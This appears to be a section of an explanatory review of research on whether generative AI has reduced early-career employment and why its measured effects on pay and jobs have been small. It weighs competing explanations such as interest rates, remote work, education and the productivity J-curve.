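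Iscenko and Curto Millet also think AI could not have reduced employment so quickly. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had occurred by June 2023, two months before OpenAI released the version of ChatGPT that offered companies privacy guarantees. They also consider information, finance, and professional and technical services especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing. These sectors employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, against fewer than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

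They also argue that a general hiring freeze can look as if it affects only young workers. Imagine an occupation with 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. By the end of the year, the 25-year-olds have turned 26 and no 22-year-olds have arrived, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk from 400 to 300. Every older group keeps its size because younger colleagues move up into it. Comparing young workers with older ones in the same occupation is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems.

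The table extends the example to show what a widening gap means, on the assumption that everyone joins at 22 and nobody leaves before 26.

| Years since hiring fell | Aged 22–25 after a one-year freeze | Aged 22–25 after a lasting cut of a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 300 | 380 |
| 2 | 300 | 360 |
| 3 | 300 | 340 |
| 4 | 300 | 320 |
| 5 | 400 | 320 |

A short hiring freeze creates a shortfall of young workers at once, and the shortfall stays the same size until the missing recruits would have turned 26. A single lasting cut in hiring creates a shortfall that widens for four years. A permanent drop in hiring of about 21% in late 2022 would give a shortfall of 14% by July 2025 and 19% by June 2026, close to the 15% and 19% in the ADP data. The widening gap is therefore good evidence that hiring has not recovered, but weaker evidence that it is still falling. Real workforces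 turn over faster than the one assumed here, so headcount would fall and level off sooner, which makes a continuing decline in hiring somewhat more plausible.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In the August revision, they adjust for how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates, and the estimate barely changes. They acknowledge that this test is limited. The measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly picks up goods-producing sectors such as construction, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The result also changes little when they exclude technology firms or computer occupations, which is evidence against explaining it simply as technology companies correcting their pandemic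 over-hiring.

The gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall, which rates alone do not easily explain. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that with the broadest set of adjustments the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that factors other than AI probably drove the earlier ones. Critics who think ChatGPT could not have changed hiring within six months therefore seem to be right about 2022 and 2023, though this does not settle what caused the later declines.

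Others blame the general state of the labour market. Torsten Slok of Apollo still argued in June that employers are neither hiring nor firing much, which hurts people looking for a first job regardless of technology (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that such a market is hard on the young, but they find the same divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, where the usual age of entry differs less between exposed and other occupations.

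### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose that remote work, rather than AI, reduced the hiring of young workers. New recruits need more supervision than experienced staff, and supervision is harder when people work from home, according to The Irish Times's (2026) account of the paper. Employers with many remote staff may therefore prefer people who already know the job. Remote work spread after the pandemic, mostly in office jobs and especially in programming, so it would affect much the same occupations as AI.

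Lambert and Schindler use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. AI exposure and remote work each predict a fall in early-career hiring when considered separately. When both are included in the same equation, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. A University of Warwick press release about the paper, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, suggests that employers could respond by redesigning hybrid work around training and mentoring.

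Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure and ran their equation on the ADP data. The outcome is the junior share of new hires compared with 2019, and the figures below are in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure in 2025.

| | AI exposure | Remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | −1.06 | −0.32 |
| Both together | −1.52 | +0.59 |

The result is the reverse of Lambert and Schindler's. The association with AI exposure holds in the joint test, and the association with remote work changes sign. The equation is the same, so the difference must come from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements, and they identify juniors by a seniority label that Revelio Labs assigns to each role. The ADP replication identifies juniors by age. A 24-year-old in a role labelled "senior analyst" therefore counts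 as junior in the ADP replication but not in Lambert and Schindler's data.

Neither result is conclusive, because few jobs have high exposure to one shock and low exposure to the other. The exceptions include bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, who are fairly exposed to AI but have to work on site, and therapists and lawyers, who can work remotely but are less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment grew more slowly in AI-exposed occupations whether or not the work could be done at home, which suggests that remote work is not the whole explanation. But in their replication, the AI coefficient was already −0.48 in 2022, almost half its 2025 value, although ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year.

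The shocks from remote work and generative AI may also interact. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. A manager who already assigns work in writing and receives the results as files can send the same instructions to a chatbot.

### Education

Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything that hurt new graduates' job prospects after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. For example, students who spent part of their degree in lockdown may have learned less, and employers may have been less willing to hire them as a result.

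When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree, the gap falls from about 18 points to 9, or from 19 to 6 in the larger sample. The 9-point gap is significant only at the 10% level, and the 6-point gap is not significant even at that level.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be the channel through which AI acts. If language models replace the knowledge that universities teach, AI should do the most damage in graduate occupations, and adjusting for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. In that case 18 points is the better estimate, but 9 is better if graduates suffered from a separate shock. They therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

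The data can do little to separate the effect of AI exposure from a general slump in graduate recruitment, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. There are therefore no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure made only a modest difference, which fits a general slump. But in occupations with fewer than 30% graduates, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. A slump in graduate recruitment cannot explain this pattern, which extended to workers up to age 30.

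### Exposed jobs before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) examines when conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen. It combines monthly unemployment claims from January 2015 to October 2025 with employment figures to estimate the risk that a worker in each broad occupational group is claiming unemployment benefits. The risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed groups, such as computing, than in unexposed ones, such as construction. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and the risk in exposed groups levelled off after the release.

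They then added the Federal Reserve's policy rate to the analysis. Exposed occupations appear to suffer a large deterioration after ChatGPT's release when the rate is left out, but once it is included, exposure to AI after the release explains almost nothing further. A researcher who treats November 2022 as the start of the AI era and ignores the rate rises that began eight months earlier would attribute the effect of those rises to AI.

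Benefit claims leave out people who never got a first job, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million online career profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 entered the most exposed tenth of jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had at the same stage, and this shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. The shortfall was just as clear for highly paid jobs, which suggests that the job market tightened for graduates in general. When every class was observed for the same length of time, the 2023 class still found exposed jobs faster than other jobs. The 2023 and 2024 graduates who took exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than their classmates only when the observation period differed between classes.

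Using three million course syllabuses, Frank and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed tasks had slightly shorter job searches and, in highly exposed occupations, slightly higher starting pay. If AI had made graduates' skills redundant, these graduates should have done worse than others. The effects are very small, and students who chose those courses may have differed in other ways.

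Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that their data show a pre-trend. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic because people could do the work at home. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The researchers attribute the first 13 points of that fall to the end of the boom, which was over by November 2022. The remaining 17 points took relative employment well below its level in 2018 and 2019, where a simple return to normal would have stopped.

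This is good evidence against the claim that the whole decline is a pandemic correction, but it doesn't show that AI caused the remaining 17 points, since other forces that began in 2022 may have continued. Frank and colleagues' finding that unemployment risk stopped rising after 2022 doesn't refute the payroll result, because unemployment claims record people who lose jobs, whereas the ADP data show a fall in hiring and no rise in separations. Frank and colleagues also point out that AI was improving before ChatGPT and that employers may act on expectations, so no single date separates the periods before and after AI.

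### ADP's clients and the rest of the country

The ADP sample may not represent American employers. It overrepresents manufacturers and wholesalers, underrepresents shops and restaurants, and includes very few firms with under ten employees. It also includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout the study period. If young people have moved to start-ups and small businesses, the sample would show a fall in their employment that did not happen in the economy as a whole.

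The American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, can be used as a check up to 2024. The table compares growth in early-career employment from 2022 to 2024 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, overall and in two sectors. Negative figures mean that growth was lower in the most exposed fifth.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | ADP | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −0.132 | −0.022 |
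| Professional, information and financial services | −0.231 | −0.213 |
| Education, health and public administration | −0.074 | +0.245 |

The overall gap in the census survey is a sixth of the one in ADP, and its interval, from −0.055 to +0.011, includes zero. The two sources give similar results for the office sectors where people use AI most, but they differ for schools, hospitals and government, where the census survey shows strong growth in exposed jobs for young people.

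Part of the discrepancy may come from the survey. The Census Bureau revised its method of estimating immigration in 2024, which changed each respondent's weight, and it advises against comparing totals across years. An unweighted count of respondents gives an overall gap of −0.047, still far from −0.132. ADP's mix of sectors doesn't explain much either. Weighting its sector gaps by the census survey's sector shares would reduce the average only from about 0.13 to 0.11.

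The direction of the ADP result therefore seems sound, but the 19% is not a reliable estimate for the whole country. The best national estimate for 2022 to 2024 is a gap of a few percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. ADP's gap has since grown to about 0.205, but no census survey for 2025 or 2026 is available yet for comparison.

### Other evidence on junior hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, who used government payroll records of quarterly hiring by age and industry. Like them, she finds that fewer young people are entering exposed work and that sensitivity to interest rates explains little of the decline. Her records are broken down by industry, not occupation, so they cannot show whether an insurer hired fewer clerks or fewer sales staff. They too contain differences that predate ChatGPT.

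Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compare firms rather than occupations, using online career profiles and job advertisements. They count a firm as an adopter if it advertises jobs dedicated to generative AI. As Frank and colleagues describe the study, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms from 2023 onwards, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the fall came from reduced hiring. Comparing firms tests the effect of AI more directly than comparing occupations does. But junior employment in the same data began to flatten relative to senior employment in mid-2022, and firms that create AI jobs may have been planning smaller teams anyway. In the Danish records, by contrast, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the decline in young people's employment. Both findings could be right if firms that recruit AI specialists change their work more than firms that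 merely provide a chatbot.

Evidence from job advertisements is mixed on whether juniors lost out more than seniors. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that vacancies for both fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that the decline in junior vacancies stabilised sooner. Frank and colleagues cite researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who found similar rates of decline for both. Advertising for non-senior jobs was weaker at the firms most exposed to AI agents, but only after September 2025, by which time Iscenko and Curto Millet's data had ended.

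Household surveys point to slower entry too. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic followed people from month to month and counted how many aged 22 to 25 started a new job. About 2% a month started one in an occupation with no observed exposure, and this held steady. Starts in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two series separated visibly in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT, the fall in starts is 14%, which is only just statistically significant. There was no such fall for workers over 25. Young people who did not start an exposed job may have stayed where they were, taken another kind of job or gone back to university, and people often misreport job changes in surveys. (TechInformed notes that Anthropic corrected the chart of these figures in March 2026 because it had the labels of the two groups reversed.)

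*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article by Atkinson and Yamco, uses the same survey and a slightly younger group, aged 20 to 24. The share working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Layoffs did not rise, and unemployed young people in exposed occupations found work about as often as others. The change was among people entering the labour force, such as students. Their chance of finding a job in an exposed occupation in their first month of looking fell by more than three percentage points from its peak in November 2023.

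Atkinson and Yamco find no similar pattern in past business cycles, which is some evidence against an ordinary downturn as the cause. They calculate that if each missing job had added one unemployed person, the national unemployment rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher. They also caution that something else linked to exposure, such as education, could be the cause. A separate Dallas Fed article finds that employment in the most exposed tenth of industries has fallen by 1% since late 2022, and that young employees account for most of the decline.

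### Graduates in the summer of 2026

A fall in hiring this concentrated should show up among recent graduates, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among them in the summer of 2026. They studied the summer because most graduates start looking for work in June, and an annual average would dilute any effect on new entrants. They compared it with each of the previous four summers, rather than with the previous spring, because unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year.

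They compared unemployment that summer with features of each occupation and found some evidence of a link to the availability of remote work, which modestly supports Lambert and Schindler. They present their results as descriptive and make no strong causal claim. The survey includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate effect.

Steady unemployment among graduates is still compatible with the payroll data. A computing graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop counts as employed in every survey. In the payroll data, the same person means one fewer worker in exposed occupations and one more in less exposed occupations, where early-career employment has grown by 10%. Atkinson and Yamco also point out that statistics on unemployment by occupation classify people by their last job. If the same graduate were still looking for work and had previously worked only as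 a cashier, they would count as an unemployed cashier.

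## Why the overall effect has looked small: the competing explanations

Generative AI speeds up many tasks in trials, yet average pay and total employment have hardly moved. The main exception is a 19% shortfall in employment among early-career workers in exposed jobs, and economists disagree about how much of it AI caused. The usual explanation for the small overall effect is that workers use AI for few of their hours, it saves only part of each of those hours, they spend the saved time on other tasks, and employers are slow to change pay and headcount. Each of these four claims has some support, but none is firmly established.

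### Few hours, modest savings, other tasks, slow employers

US workers used generative AI for 6.3% of their hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog. Even if it had doubled their speed during those hours, it would have saved only about 6% of all working time. But the effect may be concentrated in a few jobs, which a national average would hide. The St. Louis Fed reports that in late 2024 computer and mathematical workers used generative AI in nearly 12% of their hours, against 1.3% for workers in personal services. The measure also leaves out systems that answer customers without a worker, so AI could take over a growing share of call-centre work without changing the 6.3% figure.

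The survey figures imply that people do in an hour with AI what would otherwise take about an hour and twenty minutes. That is roughly a quarter less time, close to what consultants and Google engineers saved in the trials, though modest beside forecasts that assume an 80% cut. The survey question is a better reason to doubt the figures than the gap with those forecasts. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) explains that users say how many additional hours the same work would have taken without AI, in brackets that stop at "more than 4". Someone whose agent did two days' work therefore gives the same answer as someone who saved five hours. The question also misses work that people would never have attempted without AI.

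The reported time saving rose only from 2.16% of all hours in the first quarter of 2026 to 2.17% in the second, although use of agents was growing fast. Either agents saved most workers little, or the top bracket hid part of the gain. Workers who overestimate their savings would push the figure up.

The third premise, that workers move the saved time to other tasks, explains why their hours have not fallen. It explains why output has not risen only if the extra work is worth little to the employer, which may be true of some of it. Humlum and Vestergaard classified about 42% of the new tasks that Danish workers attributed to chatbots as producing more content, such as drafts, ideas and analyses. If a marketing team writes three versions of an advertisement instead of one, sales may not change.

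Slow adjustment explains the small effect on employees' pay better than the small effect on headcount, since an employer can stop hiring at any time. It is hard to explain Denmark's results this way. Hiring and firing cost little there, much as in the United States, yet workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not changed their hiring after two years. On Upwork, where prices can change immediately, writers' earnings fell within five months.

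### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later offered an explanation for such delays, the productivity J-curve. Before a firm can benefit from a general-purpose technology, it has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and put its data in order. Statisticians count the paid hours this takes as an input, but they don't count the result, which is mostly know-how, as output. Measured productivity therefore stalls or dips at first. Later it overshoots, because the firm is drawing on an asset the statistics left out.

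In this invented example, an insurer has 100 claims handlers, and six of them spend two years rebuilding the department's routines around AI.

| Year | Handling claims | Rebuilding routines | Claims per handler per day | Claims per employee per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 94 | 6 | 10 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 94 | 6 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

No one worked more slowly in the first year. Statisticians would have recorded no dip in productivity if they had counted the new routines as output, valued at the work that went into them, equal to 60 claims a day.

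Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of such a trough in Denmark. Among employers that encourage chatbots, 61% provide a company version and 39% provide training. Workers there also fit chatbots into existing work, for example by giving a coding assistant examples from the firm's own projects.

However, few workers seem to do this kind of work. Only about 17% of users at workplaces with a chatbot initiative had new tasks, and about a quarter of the new tasks were of this kind, which suggests that about 4% of users did such work. Each of those users would have to spend half the week on it to hide a saving of 2% of everyone's hours. Managers and outside consultants, whom the survey did not cover, may do more, but unmeasured investment could probably still hide only part of the gain that Danish workers report.

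The J-curve explanation is also hard to refute early on, because a technology with no effect would produce the same flat figures in the first years. But if it is right, firms that started reorganising first should come out of the trough first, which economists can check.

### O-ring automation

The O-ring theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the name to describe work in which one bad step ruins the product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. The earlier example of the four-task job uses the paper's model, in which task qualities multiply.

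The formulas that Imas sets out imply how good the machine has to be. If it takes over k of a job's n equal tasks, output rises when

machine's quality ÷ worker's earlier quality > ((n − k) ÷ n)^((n − k) ÷ k)

If the machine takes over one task in four, it needs to be only 0.42 times as good as the worker was. The threshold rises to 0.5 for two tasks and 0.63 for three. If the machine takes over all four, it must be as good as the worker was, because the worker has no remaining task to spend the freed time on.

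The theory also gives a reason firms might hold back for years. Suppose a worker does five tasks at a quality of 1, machines can match that quality, and each machine costs 1.7 units of output.

| Tasks automated | Quality of each remaining task | Output | Output minus cost of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.44 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 4.63 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.15 |
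| 4 | 5 | 5 | −1.8 |

A firm that tries one machine loses money and may give up, even though two machines together would be profitable. Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect adoption to happen in jumps even when the technology improves smoothly. They also conclude that exposure indices, which add up tasks one by one, overstate job losses.

The model predicts gains too large to explain the small ones observed. In the table, automating one task in five more than doubles output, and no trial of ordinary work has found anything close to that. The predicted gains are so large because the model assumes that quality rises in proportion to the time a worker spends on a task. A simpler bottleneck, the time taken by tasks that AI doesn't speed up, fits the evidence better. A building inspector who needs three hours for a site visit and one for the report completes two inspections in an eight-hour day.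 Even if AI wrote the report instantly, the inspector could complete at most about 2.7, a gain of a third.

### Exposure concentrated in a few tasks

Two jobs can have the same average exposure to AI but different prospects. Suppose each consists of five equal tasks. In the first job, AI does a fifth of the work in every task. In the second, it does all of one task and none of the others, so the worker can move a day a week to the four tasks where AI doesn't compete. The worker in the first job can't do this because AI competes in every task. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast between automatic telephone switching, which displaced operators, and a tool that fills in academic economists' expense reports.

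Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested this on firms' use of AI from 2010 to 2023. They used CVs to identify the employees who built each firm's AI applications, and matched the applications to O\*NET tasks. Because firms that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, the researchers used the fact that some firms had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made adoption cheaper for those firms.

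An occupation whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher lost about 14.5% of its share of the firm's employment over five years. Concentration one standard deviation higher raised the share by about 7.5%, so an occupation one standard deviation higher on both would have lost about 7%. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people, including in exposed occupations. With all three effects combined, the well-paid jobs most exposed to AI slightly increased their share of total employment relative to low-paid ones.

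Although that total was near zero, business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2% of their employment share over five years. So did some jobs with little exposure to AI. Food preparation lost share because restaurants seldom adopt AI and grew more slowly than firms that did.

Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to operate with generative AI, but their data mostly predate it, so the effects may differ in size. A firm's specialists usually build an application for one purpose, whereas a chatbot helps with writing, analysis and code. For many office jobs, that would mean broader exposure and a weaker offset.

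### Whether AI takes the skilled tasks

Autor and the economist Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect on pay depends on which tasks disappear. They start from two jobs that computers transformed. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, so their job came to require more expertise. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. The theory predicts that pay rises for accounting clerks while fewer people qualify for the job, and that pay falls for inventory clerks while more people can enter.

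| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, workers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks, real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, workers | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Pooling the two groups gives an average pay rise of about 11% over 38 years, which describes neither group. Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 US occupations. They judged how expert a task was by the words in its description, on the theory that rare words from a recognisable field indicate specialised work. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because computers made the work so productive that firms needed fewer people to do all the bookkeeping they wanted.

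Slides for a course at MIT (2026) apply the theory to an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. Output per worker rises whichever tasks are lost, but pay rises only if they were the ones needing less expertise. A press officer who writes releases and keeps a list of journalists would earn more if AI kept the list, and less if AI wrote the releases.

Freelance writers on Upwork fit half of this prediction. AI took over the skilled part of their work and their earnings fell, but they also got fewer jobs, whereas the theory predicts that more people will enter the occupation. The model assumes that people in the occupation still do the remaining tasks, so it leaves out clients who use a chatbot instead of hiring someone.

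### Four readings of a null result

When a study finds no effect on pay or employment, there may be no effect, the effect may not have appeared yet, opposite effects may cancel out, or the effect may be too small for the data to detect. The correct explanation can differ by outcome, and the explanations lead to different predictions for 2027.

| Reading | Productivity | Pay of AI users | Young workers in exposed jobs |
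|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Unrelated to AI use | Moves with non-users' pay | Shortfall closes when hiring recovers |
| Still to come | Speeds up, first at early adopters | Early adopters pull ahead | Shortfall grows, most at firms that use AI heavily |
| Opposite effects cancel | Rises at adopting firms | Flat on average, but occupations move apart | Fewer where AI takes their core tasks, more elsewhere |
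| Too small to detect | National figures show nothing clear | Gains of under 1% | Shortfall appears in payroll records, not in national totals |

Generative AI has had some effect on productivity, since support agents and office workers did their real jobs faster with it in trials. It may still have had no effect on pay and employment. The Danish earnings results are the best evidence for this, and Gan (2026), *Execution and Evaluation*, adds some support. Gan scored all of O\*NET's tasks on whether the worker produces something, such as a draft or an estimate, or judges whether it is right. White-collar occupations with more producing tasks have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, and the pattern did not change after 2022. Someone who looked only at recent years could therefore blame ChatGPT for a trend that is ten years older. The strongest evidence against the no-effect explanation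 is the shortfall of young workers, which kept widening after interest rates peaked. Call-centre employment also diverged from other office employment only after ChatGPT's release.

One explanation is that the effect is still to come. Brookings notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data. Job losses may also wait for a recession, when firms reorganise anyway, according to Goldman Sachs research reported in Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). The article also reports rising output per worker and shrinking payrolls in a few AI-heavy industries. Imas gives a reason why losses might come suddenly. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm gains far more when it is the last task in the job, because only then can it save the whole wage. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that workers in complex jobs would grow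 more valuable until they were no longer needed.

Some delayed effects could not appear by 2027. Gan argues that people learn to judge work by first doing it, so a cut in junior hiring reduces the supply of experienced reviewers only when the missing recruits would have become senior. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior reviewers, 33 retire each year, and 33 people who started ten years earlier replace them. If firms cut junior hiring by a fifth from now on, the number of reviewers stays at 1,000 for ten years, then falls slowly towards 800. Gan stresses that this prediction is untested.

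Danes who were already using chatbots by late 2023 had a year's start on many colleagues but saw no measurable gain in pay. Of the current findings, this one fits worst with the idea that the effects are delayed. Time saved per user in the United States has also hardly grown since 2024, though a learning effect should have raised it.

The theories of concentration and expertise predict effects that cancel out. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, likewise argue that changes in the content of jobs create large earnings effects that differ between workers. On Upwork, outcomes for translators and web developers moved in opposite directions. Among Danish employees, however, none of the 11 occupations showed a significant change in either direction, and workplaces that adopted AI did not replace one kind of recruit with another. The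 estimates for single occupations are too imprecise to rule out changes of several per cent, but they do rule out a divergence like that between the two kinds of clerk.

The fourth explanation is partly arithmetic. If AI cut employment by 10% in a group that makes up 5% of all workers, total employment would fall by 0.5%. In the United States that is about 800,000 people, or 17,000 a month over four years, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary monthly swings in hiring. If all of them stayed unemployed and all came from the most exposed quarter of the workforce, unemployment in that quarter would rise by two percentage points. Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison would detect that, since it can pick up a rise of about one point. But if three in four found other work, the rise would be only half a point, and the comparison would miss it even though the group had lost a tenth of its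 jobs.

A loss concentrated in one group should still be visible in records of that group. The ADP payroll data do show a fall in employment among young workers. The Danish records are precise enough to detect even a small change in young workers' share of staff, but they show none at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots. If there is a concentrated loss in Denmark, it doesn't vary with AI use across workplaces.

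### From chatbots to agents

Most of the evidence for small effects, including the Danish records, describes people who typed questions into a chatbot in 2023 and 2024. Even Carollo and colleagues, who found small effects in the United States, completed most of their analysis in June 2026. Brookings warns that conclusions that are sound for one generation of models could quickly become obsolete.

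Of the findings about chatbots, the size of the gains is the least likely to carry over to agents. A chatbot does one step and hands the result back, so the worker has to check it and start the next. In the theoretical model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it, and gains arrive only when AI is good enough to make longer chains worthwhile. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes a ten-step job without a mistake 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 90% of the time. A modest improvement per step can therefore turn a tool that needs constant supervision into one that can do the job unsupervised. Years of small effects from chatbots are weak evidence that agents will have small effects.

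Checking may then become the bottleneck. Gan describes this with a simple formula. The share of output that gets checked is

m + (1 − m) × (human checking capacity ÷ human checking needed)

where m is the share that a machine can check. If m is 0.2 and reviewers can handle half of the rest, 60% gets checked. If agents double the volume of work, the share falls to 40%. Where m is close to 1, as in code with thorough automatic tests, extra volume does little harm.

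Gan looked for this strain on reviewers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Submissions have received about four reviews each since 2021, so the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions. But since 2022, reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident. The strain should have been greater for papers whose claims can't be settled by a test, but Gan found no such difference, so the cause of these changes remains unclear.

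The limits that depend on people and firms apply to agents as they did to chatbots. An agent that finishes a report overnight doesn't change when a Danish office worker next negotiates pay, or how many more insurance policies customers buy when claims handling gets cheaper. Hiring may be the exception, because employers can act on what they expect agents to do, as the early slowdown in job advertisements at the US firms most exposed to agents suggests.
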